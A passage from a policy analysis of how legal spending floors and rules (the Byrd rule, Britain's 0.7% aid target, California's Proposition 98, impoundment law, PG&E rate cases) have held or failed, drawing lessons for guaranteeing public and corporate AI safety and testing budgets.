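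Many of the tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025. Extending them counts as a cost under a *current-law* baseline, which assumes that they expire, but not under a *current-policy* baseline, which assumes that they continue. The Hill's *Democrats fail to overturn ruling* reports that, under the current-law baseline, the tax provisions would have added an estimated $3.5 trillion to deficits by 2034 and more afterwards, which would have broken the Byrd rule. Under the current-policy baseline, they added no more than $1.5 trillion by 2034 and nothing to the on-budget deficit after that.

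Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, chose current policy as the baseline and said section 312 of the 1974 budget act gave him the authority to do so. Democrats wanted the parliamentarian, the Senate's non-partisan adviser on its rules, to consider whether this was allowed. A committee spokesperson told the Deseret News (2025) that no meeting was needed because section 312 let Graham set the baseline. The Hill's *Graham claims sole authority to decide if GOP megabill complies* reports that the presiding senator then announced he would uphold a budgetary objection to the bill only if Graham confirmed the violation. Democrats appealed, and the Senate Periodical Press Gallery's *Monday, June 30th, 2025* (2025) records that the Senate upheld the chair's decision by 53 votes to 47.

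The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the principle that senators decide such questions and the parliamentarian only advises them. This correctly describes the Senate's powers, but it also means that a 60-vote rule protects a minority only as long as a majority cannot redefine what the rule measures. The text of the Byrd rule did not change. OMB had to use the current-law baseline for the offset ledger, so the same tax cuts were counted as nearly free in the Senate in June and very expensive on the ledger in January. OMB objected in a footnote and listed the act as saving $1.4 trillion on its preferred baseline.

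A safety budget could fail in the same way. Suppose a law bars Congress from cutting spending on AI testing below its baseline, and a $100 million testing programme is about to expire. If the baseline assumes the programme continues, renewing it at $60 million is a $40 million cut and breaks the law. If the baseline assumes it expires, the same renewal is a $60 million increase. A dollar amount written into the law would be harder to reinterpret, although inflation would slowly reduce its value.

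### Whether one Congress can bind the next

All these escapes were possible because Congress can change or override its earlier laws by an ordinary vote. The traditional view is that it cannot give up this power. The Supreme Court wrote in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding one. On this view, a law requiring a two-thirds vote for its own repeal would have no force, because voters elect each new Congress with the same powers as the last.

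The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule disputed this in 2002, arguing that nothing in the Constitution's text or structure forbids entrenchment. They argued that legislatures already bind their successors when they borrow money, sign contracts or sell land, and that a firm commitment can be just as beneficial in ordinary legislation. They concluded that Congress should be able to entrench a statute and that courts should enforce the entrenchment.

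John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky, also law professors, replied that entrenchment would violate both the Constitution and basic democratic principles. A later Congress that has to pay an inherited debt can still pass whatever laws it likes, but a two-thirds requirement for repeal takes away some of its power to legislate. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport took a position between the two, arguing that a rule should need a supermajority to repeal only if it took a supermajority to pass. Otherwise, a narrow majority that expected to lose the next election could entrench its whole programme before leaving office.

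That last objection seems the most serious for anyone who wants to entrench safety spending, because a 51-to-49 majority that could pass a permanent spending floor for AI testing could also permanently ban that testing.

Ho (2015), in *Budgeting on Autopilot*, points out that both sides agree courts rarely if ever enforce such commitments in practice. Ho argues that automatic cuts therefore influence Congress only through its members' reluctance to break rules, and that the cuts make political choices look like neutral necessities. This slightly underestimates automatic cuts, because OMB carries them out unless Congress passes a law to stop them, and in 2013 a divided Congress could not agree on one.

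The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Independent Payment Advisory Board, which would propose savings whenever Medicare spending was projected to grow faster than a target. The savings would take effect automatically unless Congress replaced them. The act also tried to entrench the board by restricting how Congress could abolish it. Congress could do so only through a resolution introduced in January 2017 and passed by three-fifths of the members of each chamber by August 15 of that year.

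Congress missed the deadline but still abolished the board in February 2018, through an ordinary section of the act that raised the spending caps by $296 billion. The Senate passed the act with 71 votes. The House passed it with only 240, short of the 261 that make up three-fifths of its members, but the repeal still took effect.

The board was easy to repeal because it had critics in both parties, no president had ever appointed a member, and it had never proposed a cut. Its repeal shows that the clause could not stop a determined majority, but is weak evidence about whether such a clause might delay a hesitant one. Garrett suggests that repeal is harder when interest groups value a rule and can punish members of Congress who vote against it, but the board had no staff or beneficiaries to do this.

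### Why a floor is harder than a cap

Nearly all these rules try to stop Congress from spending or borrowing, whereas a floor on AI safety spending has to make somebody spend. Congress can keep within a cap by doing nothing, but it has to act to fund next year's AI testing, because the Constitution allows no money to leave the Treasury without an appropriation, and annual appropriations expire. The ability of 41 senators to block a bill therefore helps preserve a cap but can leave a floor unfunded.

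Points of order have the same limitation. Congress could adopt a rule against voting on any bill that funds government purchases of AI systems unless the bill also includes $100 million for testing them. Members who wanted the purchases would have a reason to fund the tests. But the tests would get no money if no bill passed, and members could waive the rule like any other.

An automatic increase is also harder to carry out than an automatic cut. OMB can cut a list of accounts by 5% with simple arithmetic. To spend 5% more on testing, an agency has to find qualified staff, computing capacity and tests worth running. Officials who dislike the work can do it slowly or badly. The president may let the money expire, as Donald Trump set out to do with $810 million of other spending in September 2026, according to the Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026).

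Direct spending comes closest to a guaranteed minimum. Permanent laws govern it, so payments continue when Congress is deadlocked, and recipients notice at once if they stop. Medicare alone has tens of millions of recipients. An AI testing programme could also have a permanent appropriation, but few voters would notice if Congress took it away.

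## Spending shares written into law for British aid and Californian schools

Most proposals for AI safety budgets ask for a share of a resource, such as a third of research spending or a fifth of a company's chips. Britain and California have each written a minimum spending share into law. Since 2015 a British statute has set overseas aid at 0.7% of national income, and since 1988 California's constitution has guaranteed its schools minimum funding, often about 40% of the state's main revenue. Both governments have spent less than this in some years. When that happened, British ministers had to explain the shortfall to Parliament, whereas California owed money to its schools.

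### Britain's duty to explain

The UK's *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* requires a secretary of state to ensure that aid reaches 0.7% of gross national income every calendar year. If the annual report shows that aid fell short, the minister must give Parliament a statement explaining why and describing any steps towards meeting the target the following year. Where relevant, the statement must refer to economic circumstances, fiscal circumstances such as the effect on taxes and borrowing, or events abroad.

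Under Section 3, this statement is the only means of holding the government to account. Failure to meet the duty does not make anything the government does unlawful, so a charity that lost its grant could not ask a court to order the spending. The section covers cases where the duty "will or may not be" met as well as past misses, so the courts could not intervene even if a minister announced a miss years ahead.

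Fox (2025), in *Breaching the 0.7% international aid target*, recounts that a Commons committee examined a nearly identical draft of the aid bill in 2010 and warned that it would give governments an easy excuse for missing the target. When the bill came up, MPs spent five minutes on its two accountability clauses. Supporters expected embarrassment to keep ministers to the target.

Britain's aid law may have kept spending on target for a while. Britain first spent 0.7% of national income on aid in 2013, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the Official Development Assistance target* (2017), and stayed at that level until 2020. But it had met the target for two years before the act passed, and all three main parties had promised to meet it, so the law itself may have made little difference.

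### From 0.7% to 0.3%

In November 2020, during the pandemic, the government announced a "temporary" cut to 0.5%. Ministers first said they would legislate to permit it, then decided they did not need to. Lord Garnier, a former solicitor general, objected that the law allowed a government to miss the target but not to plan to miss it. He may have been right about the duty, but section 3 gave nobody a way to enforce it.

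Fox describes how the Commons eventually got a vote. In June 2021 Andrew Mitchell, a former development secretary, tried to restore the target by amending an unrelated bill. The Speaker ruled the amendment out of scope but demanded that the government let MPs decide. On July 13 the government proposed a motion under which aid would return to 0.7% only when official forecasts showed, "on a sustainable basis", that the government was not borrowing for day-to-day spending and that underlying debt was falling. The chancellor, Rishi Sunak, said that if MPs rejected the motion, aid would go back to 0.7%, probably with tax rises or cuts elsewhere. It passed by 35 votes. The motion was non-binding and came from only one of the two houses that had passed the act, but in practice it replaced an annual duty with two conditions tied to the public finances.

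Labour won the 2024 election on a promise to restore 0.7% "as soon as fiscal circumstances allow". In February 2025 the new government announced a cut to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence. Prospect's *Foreign aid in numbers* cites estimates that this would leave £9.2 billion for aid in 2027, compared with £15.4 billion at 0.5%. The act still requires 0.7%, which would be about £21.5 billion, more than twice what the government plans to spend.

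As foreign secretary, Cooper (2026) repeated in *Official Development Assistance Programme Allocations 2026 to 2029* that Britain would return to spending 0.7% of national income on aid when circumstances allow. But *UK aid spending to 2029*, a report by the official aid watchdog ICAI, found no sign of planning for a return, and official forecasts suggest one could not happen before 2029. The minister's next statement to Parliament will presumably describe few steps towards the target.

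### Refugee costs at home

International rules let a donor country count as aid the cost of supporting refugees and asylum seekers during their first year in the country. Britain would have to house these people whatever its aid target was, so counting the cost as aid is a legal form of relabelling. The table combines ICAI's figures with totals from Bond's *A day of statistics painting a bleak picture for the world’s poorest* (2026) and refugee costs from Charity Times' *UK aid spend falls by over £1 billion in 2025*. The 2025 figures are provisional, and those in the last row are planned.

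| | Total aid | Refugee costs in Britain | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £15.3 billion | £4.2 billion | £11.1 billion |
| 2024 | £14.1 billion | £2.8 billion | £11.3 billion |
| 2025 | £13.0 billion | £2.4 billion | £10.6 billion |
| 2027-28 | £8.8 billion | £1.8 billion | £7.0 billion |

British aid came to 0.43% of national income in 2025, or 0.35% without the cost of hosting refugees. Without that cost, the share should fall to about 0.24% by 2027-28, a level last seen in 1999. In 2024 Britain spent £1 billion more on hosting refugees than on humanitarian aid, according to ICAI's *Management of UK aid budget not always based on clear priorities*.

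The government made this worse by treating the target as a ceiling as well as a floor. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) adjusted its own spending late in the year to keep total aid on target, cutting overseas programmes when refugee costs rose. When those costs fell, it at least had to spend the savings on other aid. The government ended this arrangement in 2025, which gave the FCDO a predictable three-year budget, but it no longer guarantees that total aid will reach even 0.3%. Bond, a network of aid organisations, calculates in *How UK ODA cuts were effectively more than doubled* (2026) that the change more than doubled the 2025 cut, to at least £1.2 billion.

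Aid that Britain gave to many international organisations under agreements lasting several years was harder to cut, so the reductions that began in July 2020 fell mostly on programmes it ran with individual countries. The multi-year agreements slowed the cuts more than the act did.

### California's minimum for schools

In November 1988, 51% of voters approved Proposition 98, which added a minimum level of funding for schools and community colleges to California's constitution. Supporters wanted to take school funding out of politics, while opponents objected to guaranteeing money regardless of how well schools spent it or what else the state needed. A recession soon made the minimum hard to meet, and in 1990 voters approved Proposition 111, which loosened it in bad years. *A Historical Review of Proposition 98* (2017), by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's non-partisan fiscal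 adviser, describes the three tests that now set the minimum.

| Test | Amount |
|---|---|
| Test 1 | About 40% of General Fund revenue (the state's main pot of tax money), plus local property tax |
| Test 2 | Last year's funding, adjusted for attendance and growth in personal income per head |
| Test 3 | Last year's funding, adjusted for attendance and growth in General Fund revenue per head, plus 0.5% |

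The state takes the lower of Tests 2 and 3, compares it with Test 1, and uses the higher of the two:

minimum = max(Test 1, min(Test 2, Test 3))

Suppose schools received 100 last year and attendance has not changed. Personal income per head rises by 4%, but revenue per head falls by 5%. Test 2 gives 104 and Test 3 gives 95.5. If Test 1 gives 90, the minimum is 95.5. A simple share of revenue would have let funding fall to 90, so the other tests reduce the loss to schools when revenue shrinks.

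The legislature can suspend the minimum for one year with a two-thirds vote in each house. The constitution requires the suspension to be in a separate bill from the budget, as Micheli quotes in *Language Needed for a Prop. 98 Suspension Bill*, so members have to vote on it openly. Members of the US Congress avoided such a vote when they cancelled their offset debts.

Suspending the minimum also creates an obligation called the *maintenance factor*. It starts as the gap between what schools received and the higher of Tests 1 and 2, and grows each year with attendance and personal income. The state must pay it down when revenue per head grows faster than personal income per head. The same obligation arises without a vote when Test 3 sets the minimum. In the example above, the state would owe 8.5.

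The rule aims to bring annual funding back to where it would have been, without necessarily returning the money schools missed in between. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 98 Maintenance Factor* (2012) compares this to teachers who give up a raise one year for larger raises later. Their salaries catch up, but the district keeps what it saved before then. Restoring the annual level can still be worth far more than a single repayment. In 2005 the governor proposed turning an outstanding $3.9 billion obligation into a one-time debt, and the Legislative Analyst's Office (2005) estimated that this change could save the state roughly $4 billion a year in later years.

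### Three suspensions

California has suspended the minimum outright three times.

| Fiscal year | Shortfall | Restoration |
|---|---|---|
| 2004-05 | About $2 billion intended, more in practice | $2.1 billion in 2005-06, then $2.7 billion scheduled over seven years after a lawsuit |
| 2010-11 | $4.9 billion, or $1.3 billion after repayments credited that year | Payments on the combined balance, including $5.2 billion in 2012-13 and $5.7 billion in 2014-15 |
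| 2023-24 | $8.0 billion | $8.3 billion in 2024-25 |

The California Teachers Association sued over the first suspension, arguing that schools had received less than the legislature intended. Before the court ruled, the state agreed to a $2.7 billion settlement that covered both 2004-05 and the following year. British aid charities have no equivalent legal claim.

The 2010-11 figures come from the California Department of Finance's *2010-11 Proposition 98 Certification Factors*. Test 3 had already created a $9.9 billion obligation to schools in one year, during the recession of 2008-09. The total owed reached $11.2 billion and did not fall below $1 billion until 2014-15. Children who were in school during those six years did not get the lost spending back when funding recovered.

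In 2024 the governor and school groups agreed to suspend $5.5 billion, and the legislature then added $2.8 billion, according to LAist. The California School Boards Association (CSBA) expected about half to come back the next year and the rest later. CSBA later reported that the whole amount had instead come due at once, because growth in the AI industry had raised tax revenue.

### What schools lost and recovered after 2023-24

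According to the California Department of Finance's *Proposition 98 Final Certification*, schools received $98.5 billion in 2023-24 and the suspension created an obligation of $8.0 billion. Without the suspension, the minimum would have been $106.5 billion. Personal income per head then grew by 3.6%, and the formula treated attendance as unchanged, so the obligation rose to $8.3 billion (8.0 × 1.036).

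The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 98 Key Inputs and Outcomes Under 2026-27 Budget Package* (2026) puts the 2024-25 minimum at $124.9 billion, including the full $8.3 billion repayment. The remaining $116.6 billion came from Test 1, which depends on current revenue, and would have been the same without the suspension.

| In billions of dollars | 2023-24 | 2024-25 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
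| No suspension | 106.5 | 116.6 | 223.1 |
| Suspension, with repayment added to Test 1 | 98.5 | 124.9 | 223.4 |
| Suspension, with repayment added to Test 2 | 98.5 | 116.6 | 215.1 |

The middle row shows what happened. Schools got their money a year late, with a little growth, so the suspension worked like a loan from the schools to the state.

The last row uses a method the state applied in 1994-95. It adds the repayment to Test 2 and gives schools the higher of that total and Test 1. Last year's $98.5 billion would have grown to $102.0 billion, and the repayment would have brought it to $110.3 billion. Test 1 was already higher, so schools would have received nothing extra and permanently lost the $8.0 billion. The constitution's wording can be read to allow either method, and the state switched to the more generous one in 2012-13. The Legislative Analyst's Office opposed the switch at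 the time, partly because in some conditions schools would receive more than a dollar for each extra dollar of revenue. A rule that requires a company to make up missed safety spending would need to specify in advance how the repayment is added to the normal requirement.

### Ways around the minimum

California can also reduce what it owes by shrinking the revenue base, which is easier than a suspension. In 2011-12 the state redirected $5.1 billion of sales tax to local public safety programmes and stopped counting it as General Fund revenue, which lowered the minimum by $2.1 billion. A lawsuit by school boards failed in the lower court, and voters later approved the change.

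The state can also count more programmes as education. In 1992 an appeal court let it include child care, holding that the legislature had broad discretion over what serves public education. In 2016 another court ruled that the state could not move some preschool costs into the guarantee without raising the minimum to match, and the state appealed. Legislators do seem to worry about lawsuits, because they included clauses in three early budgets that would suspend the guarantee if particular challenges succeeded or conflicts arose.

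The state can also pay schools late. When revenue turns out higher than expected, the minimum rises and the state owes schools the difference, but the constitution does not say when it must pay. EdCal's *Final state budget maintains Prop. 98 withholding* (2026) reports that the latest budget leaves about $3.9 billion for 2025-26 unpaid until the budget revision of May 2027. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 98 Guarantee and K-12 Spending Plan* (2026), if the debt is still outstanding once the state has finalised its calculation, the state controller must pay it automatically. However, the governor's finance director sets the schedule, which can run over several years.

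With all these adjustments, it is hard to tell whether Proposition 98 has raised school funding. The Legislative Analyst's Office compared actual funding with what schools would have received if their 1988-89 budget had grown with attendance and inflation. Funding was above that level in 13 of the next 26 years and below it in the other 13. Spending per pupil also grew at about the same pace as in the rest of the country. The office found no evidence that the constitutional rule's eight formulas had increased funding, and it advised the state to be very cautious about adopting more of them. This result is disappointing, but it does not rule out an effect, since legislators might have let school funding fall behind without the guarantee.

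### An explanation or a debt

Britain's 2025 aid was about £8.2 billion short of 0.7% of national income, a similar number to California's $8.0 billion suspension. The British government owes only a statement to Parliament for that year, and returning aid to 0.7% later would not restore the missing money. A British minister who cuts aid therefore keeps the whole saving, while California's legislature mostly delayed the spending.

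The obligation to repay schools later deters cuts less than it appears to, because the legislators who suspend the minimum may have left office by the time the state repays it. It may even make suspension easier to agree to, since school groups can accept a cut that they expect to recover. But California would struggle to move money permanently to another priority, as Britain did. Unless voters changed the constitution, the legislature would need a two-thirds vote every year to suspend the minimum, and the state's debt to schools would keep growing.

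A developer could adopt either design. OpenAI's letter to the senators about its compute pledge was roughly a British-style explanation, without the annual deadline. Under a Californian rule, a laboratory that promised safety research 20 of its 100 chips and delivered 12 would owe the other 8, and the number owed would have to grow with its total number of chips to restore the lost share. Making up the shortfall later would still do little for work with a deadline. If a laboratory skips testing before it releases a model, extra testing a year later cannot prevent harm the model has already done.

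The main argument for the British design is that elected governments should be able to change their priorities. Cooper (2026) told the Commons that Britain faced its most serious security situation for a generation and that national security was the government's first duty. Parliament could not have foreseen that situation in 2015, and if judges could enforce the 0.7%, they would be deciding whether billions of pounds went to aid or defence. The requirement to explain a missed target still gives opponents a regular occasion to object. Fox accepts that governments may change course but thinks they should then amend or repeal the act, which would require a vote in both houses. Ministers can avoid that vote by leaving the target in law while planning to miss it.

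California's design also lets elected politicians respond to an emergency if two-thirds of them agree that there is one. Its defenders can reasonably say that schools should not bear the full cost of every recession just because their budget is large and easy to cut. The drawbacks are that a minority of legislators can block a change most voters want, and that later legislatures inherit debts they did not choose. These are serious objections to binding a government, but they apply less to a company that cuts its own safety budget, because the public does not elect its executives.

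## Public money for AI evaluators and the power to withhold it

Britain and the United States each have a public body that tests AI models. Both are much newer and smaller than Britain's aid programme or California's school system, and no law guarantees them a minimum budget. Their funding depends on yearly decisions by ministers and legislators and, in the United States, on whether the president lets agencies spend what Congress has approved.

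### Britain's AI Security Institute

In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. That November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and promised to continue its annual funding at the 2024-25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. The government also promised the institute priority access to new national supercomputers, one of which, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in July 2025. Priority put the institute near the front of the queue but did not entitle it to a specific number of chip-hours.

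The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The table shows the main sums since 2023.

| Announcement | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce, April 2023 | £100 million | No yearly breakdown |
| DSIT research budget for 2025-26 | £66 million | One year |
| Spending review, June 2025 | £240 million | Four years, 2026-27 to 2029-30 |
| Budget package, October 2026 | £120 million extra | Not stated |

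Civil Service World's *Spending Review* listed the £240 million among the programmes that DSIT's new settlement would fund. DSIT (2025) later divided it into £60 million a year, 9% less than the £66 million for 2025-26. If inflation runs at 2%, the £60 million for 2029-30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025-26 prices. DSIT says the money should maintain the institute's current operations, although DSIT's own research budget will grow faster than inflation over the same years.

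The extra £120 million may more than reverse this cut, depending on how many years it covers. Spread over the three years from 2027-28, it would raise the budget to £100 million a year, but over six years it would add only £20 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the period, although it gives a three-year period for £23 million of new money for an economics institute. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* notes that the increase followed security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, so it is weak evidence of what ministers would spend in a year without such incidents.

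Ministers can also take planned money back. DSIT calls its figures a guide and says it may move money between years, reallocate what a programme fails to spend, and reduce investment that is not delivering results. Money committed by contract is harder to cut. In the same plans, the Met Office's budget rises to £456 million in 2027-28 because the government must make a payment on a supercomputer. The National Audit Office (2025) found that long-term contracts DSIT cannot cancel took up 34% of its allocation for the four years to 2028-29. If the Treasury cut that allocation by 10%, DSIT's other spending would have to fall by about 15% on average.

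The institute's spending is harder to see. DSIT as a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024-25, but this total does not show whether the institute underspent. DSIT (2026) reports in its latest accounts that the institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff and tested over 30 advanced models, so it has evidently received a good deal of money.

The institute is a directorate of DSIT and has no Act of Parliament of its own. Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state, renamed it the AI Security Institute at a conference in February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the responsible Commons committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Ministers could also narrow its work or merge it with another team without a vote in Parliament.

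### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American body began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to make the centre permanent, said it had kept many of the institute's functions.

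CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every four hours.

Congress funds CAISI through NIST's research account, which received about $1.2 billion for 2026, rather than through a separate appropriation. The statement that accompanied the spending act, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of that to CAISI. This sets a minimum for NIST's AI work but not for CAISI, so NIST could give the centre $1 million and still follow the statement.

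The Trump administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). But the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House's version would provide slightly less, at $725.4 million. CAISI's increase would therefore have to come from other laboratories already facing cuts.

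Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when fiscal 2027 began on October 1. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reports that a temporary law funds military construction until December 11, largely at 2026 levels. If NIST is funded on the same terms, CAISI has presumably not yet received its increase.

Several bills would give CAISI a basis in law:

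- The Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators from both parties introduced in February 2026, revives a bill that a Senate committee approved in 2024.
- The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.
- Obernolte's H.R. 9363 would provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June.

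None of them appears to have become law. Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He proposed an amendment for that amount in committee but withdrew it because he could not yet know what the centre would need. The $20 million left in his bill is less than the administration requested for 2027.

A permanent law could still help with hiring. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the committee that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". Recruiting them is probably easier if they expect the centre to exist when their tour ends.

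### From an announcement to a payment

American public money passes through five stages before it pays for a test, and an evaluator can lose it at any of them.

| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A president or minister promises a sum | It has no period, or includes money already in the budget |
| Authorisation | Congress establishes a programme and may set an amount for it | Congress never funds it |
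| Appropriation | Congress provides the money | Congress provides less, or passes only a temporary measure |
| Release | OMB, the president's budget office, lets the agency use the money | OMB delays it or holds it back |
| Spending | The agency hires people and signs contracts | The agency acts too slowly and the money expires |

An agency can sometimes skip the second stage, as CAISI has done for three years. But an appropriation does not guarantee that the money will be spent either. The timeline that Gates and Szakal presented in June 2026 shows the executive branch reviewing NIST's 2026 spending plan after Congress had already approved the money.

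British ministers have more control over such funding than an American president, who is supposed to need Congress's agreement to cancel an appropriation. Parliament approves DSIT's spending in large totals, and DSIT decides how much of it the institute gets. A minister could cut the institute's £60 million to £40 million without defying Parliament, by revising a plan that DSIT already calls a guide.

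### The 45-day rule

The Impoundment Control Act, part of the 1974 budget law that followed Nixon's refusals to spend, sets out how a president can ask for that agreement. Impoundment is the executive's refusal or delay in spending money that Congress has appropriated. The act works as follows:

1. The president sends Congress a special message proposing to cancel, or *rescind*, particular appropriations.
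2. The administration may withhold the money for 45 days of continuous congressional session.
3. Congress can approve all or part of the proposal in a bill that the Senate cannot filibuster.
4. If Congress has not approved the cancellation when the 45 days end, the administration must release the money. If it does not, the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, can sue.

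A president who only wants to delay spending must send a different message and have a reason the act allows. Bobby Kogan, a former OMB adviser, points out in Talking Points Memo's *Russ Vought Insists He Has a Neat Trick to Override Congress* that disliking the programme is not an allowed reason.

Under this procedure, Trump asked Congress on June 3, 2025, to cancel spending, and that summer Congress approved about $9 billion of cuts, including all federal funding for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. The Cato Institute's *Republicans Should Cut Waste While Avoiding Pocket Rescissions* notes that these cuts were safe from later legal challenge because Congress had passed them. The act therefore does not protect a programme that loses its majority in Congress.

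### Running out the clock

The procedure depends on the money still being available after 45 days, but many appropriations expire when the fiscal year ends on September 30. In late August 2025, Trump proposed cancelling $4.9 billion of foreign aid. This was a *pocket rescission*, a proposal made so late that the money expires before the 45 days are up. No president had used one in nearly 50 years, according to *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending approved*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News.

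Aid groups sued, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding the money while the case continued. The fiscal year ended within days, so this provisional order was enough to let the cut stand. The Court gave weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs. The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* explains that the Court also held that the plaintiffs probably could not sue to force the spending, and that it did not decide whether the tactic was legal.

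Trump used the tactic again on September 25, 2026, this time for $810 million from 11 accounts, mostly for domestic programmes such as services for refugees. The House had already adjourned until November. OMB ordered agencies not to spend the money, which expired five days later. Seven states have sued. Their case may be stronger than the aid groups' because most of the money has little to do with foreign affairs, but it could still fail because of the Supreme Court's doubts about who can sue. The Court has apparently not yet ruled on the tactic itself.

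As its critics describe it, the administration's argument relies on a gap in the act. The act lets the president withhold money for 45 days after a proposal but has no rule for money that expires during that time. On this reading, an administration that sends its proposal in September is using the procedure as Congress wrote it.

GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) rejects this, arguing that the act allows only temporary withholding and that the administration must make the money available unless Congress passes a bill cancelling it. GAO finds support for this reading in the act's history, Supreme Court precedent and Congress's constitutional control of spending. Devin O'Connor of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, adds that the act requires a president to send Congress the cancellation request as soon as he decides not to spend the money. Susan Collins,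 the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, accused OMB of deliberately holding back the 2026 money for months.

GAO's reading seems more plausible. Under the administration's reading, if Congress did nothing, a programme would survive a cut proposed in March but not one proposed in September. It is hard to see why legislators would have wanted that in an act meant to restrain Nixon. But GAO's opinion did not get the money spent. The comptroller general can sue, but a lawsuit that starts after 45 days is of little use if the money expires after five days.

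Congress could close the gap. Representative Brendan Boyle has proposed that OMB release money at least 90 days before it expires, giving agencies time to spend it or go to court. Republican leaders have refused to ban last-quarter proposals to cancel funding or to extend the life of the cancelled foreign aid money.

### Money that lasts longer

One way to guard against a pocket rescission is to give the money a later expiry date. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draft for 2027 would give the International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports, $590 million, of which $102 million would remain available until September 2028. Such *multi-year* money gives an agency an extra year to hire people and sign contracts, although a president could still try the same tactic in the last weeks before the money expires. Congress can also cancel multi-year money. It had funded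 public broadcasting two years ahead to shield it from politics, but the 2025 act cancelled both years' money.

No-year money never expires, so a president cannot cancel it by waiting. Congress has usually funded NIST's research account this way, so CAISI's budget is probably safe from a pocket rescission. But no-year money may stay unspent for a long time, which makes it tempting to legislators looking for savings, and Congress can take back earlier appropriations. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*, Congress took back $100 million in 2024 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for new government computer systems.

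A more basic problem for CAISI is that the long-lasting money belongs to NIST. NIST could spend the whole account on other laboratories without impounding anything, and CAISI could still end up with no budget. Setting a minimum for CAISI in the spending act itself would fix this. The Senate draft includes such a minimum for the International Trade Administration, requiring it to spend "not less than" $16.4 million on enforcing trade rules against China.

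An evaluator could also charge developers for each test. Its income would then grow with the number of models it tested, whereas the AI Security Institute's basic budget stays at £60 million however many models it has to test. If a law set the fee and required the test, a developer could not end the arrangement the way OpenAI can with the assessors it chose. However, fee income would fall if developers paused their releases, even if the evaluator had urgent work investigating the cause.

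An agency that collects fees may still need the legislature's permission to spend them. The International Trade Administration would keep $12 million of its fees in 2027, but only because the Senate draft makes an exception to the law on handling public receipts. The draft also includes the fees in the $590 million total, so Congress would still decide how much the agency could spend.

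## Safety spending ordered by regulators and courts at PG&E and Boeing

Governments can also require a company to spend money on safety work. California's utility regulator approves a safety budget for PG&E, which supplies gas and electricity to much of the state. Federal prosecutors had Boeing promise to spend $455 million on compliance, quality and safety after two of its aircraft crashed. Neither company can cancel its obligation by rewriting its own policy, as an AI developer can. But PG&E could use much of the money for other things, and only prosecutors can now enforce Boeing's promise.

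### How customers pay for a safety budget

Every few years, in a *general rate case*, PG&E asks the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to approve what it expects to spend, including the cost of inspecting and replacing gas pipes. The commission then sets the rates customers must pay, which should bring in the approved amount plus a profit on the money PG&E has invested in pipes and other equipment. PG&E does not generally have to spend the money as forecast. If it collects $100 for pipeline work and spends $80, it can use the other $20 elsewhere or keep it as profit.

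This freedom lets PG&E deal with a dangerous leak that nobody forecast, and gives it more reason to look for cheaper methods, because it keeps the savings until the next rate case. But the accounts show the same 20% underspend whether the company did all the work for less or skipped a fifth of it. Ava Community Energy's *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) describes the risk that customers will pay twice for work the company skipped.

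### What auditors found after San Bruno

On September 9, 2010, one of PG&E's gas transmission pipes, the large lines that carry gas over long distances, exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The explosion killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had Overland Consulting compare what PG&E had collected for its gas system with what it had spent. According to the Consumer Federation of California's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*, Overland first reported that the company had diverted tens of millions of dollars from maintaining its transmission pipes.

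Overland then looked at the smaller lines that deliver gas to homes and businesses. AP's *Audit* (2013) reported that more than $50 million that PG&E collected for pipeline improvements between 1999 and 2010 was not used for that purpose. Overland could not say exactly where the money went and blamed ineffective executive management. PG&E disputed some of the findings, according to Claims Journal (2013).

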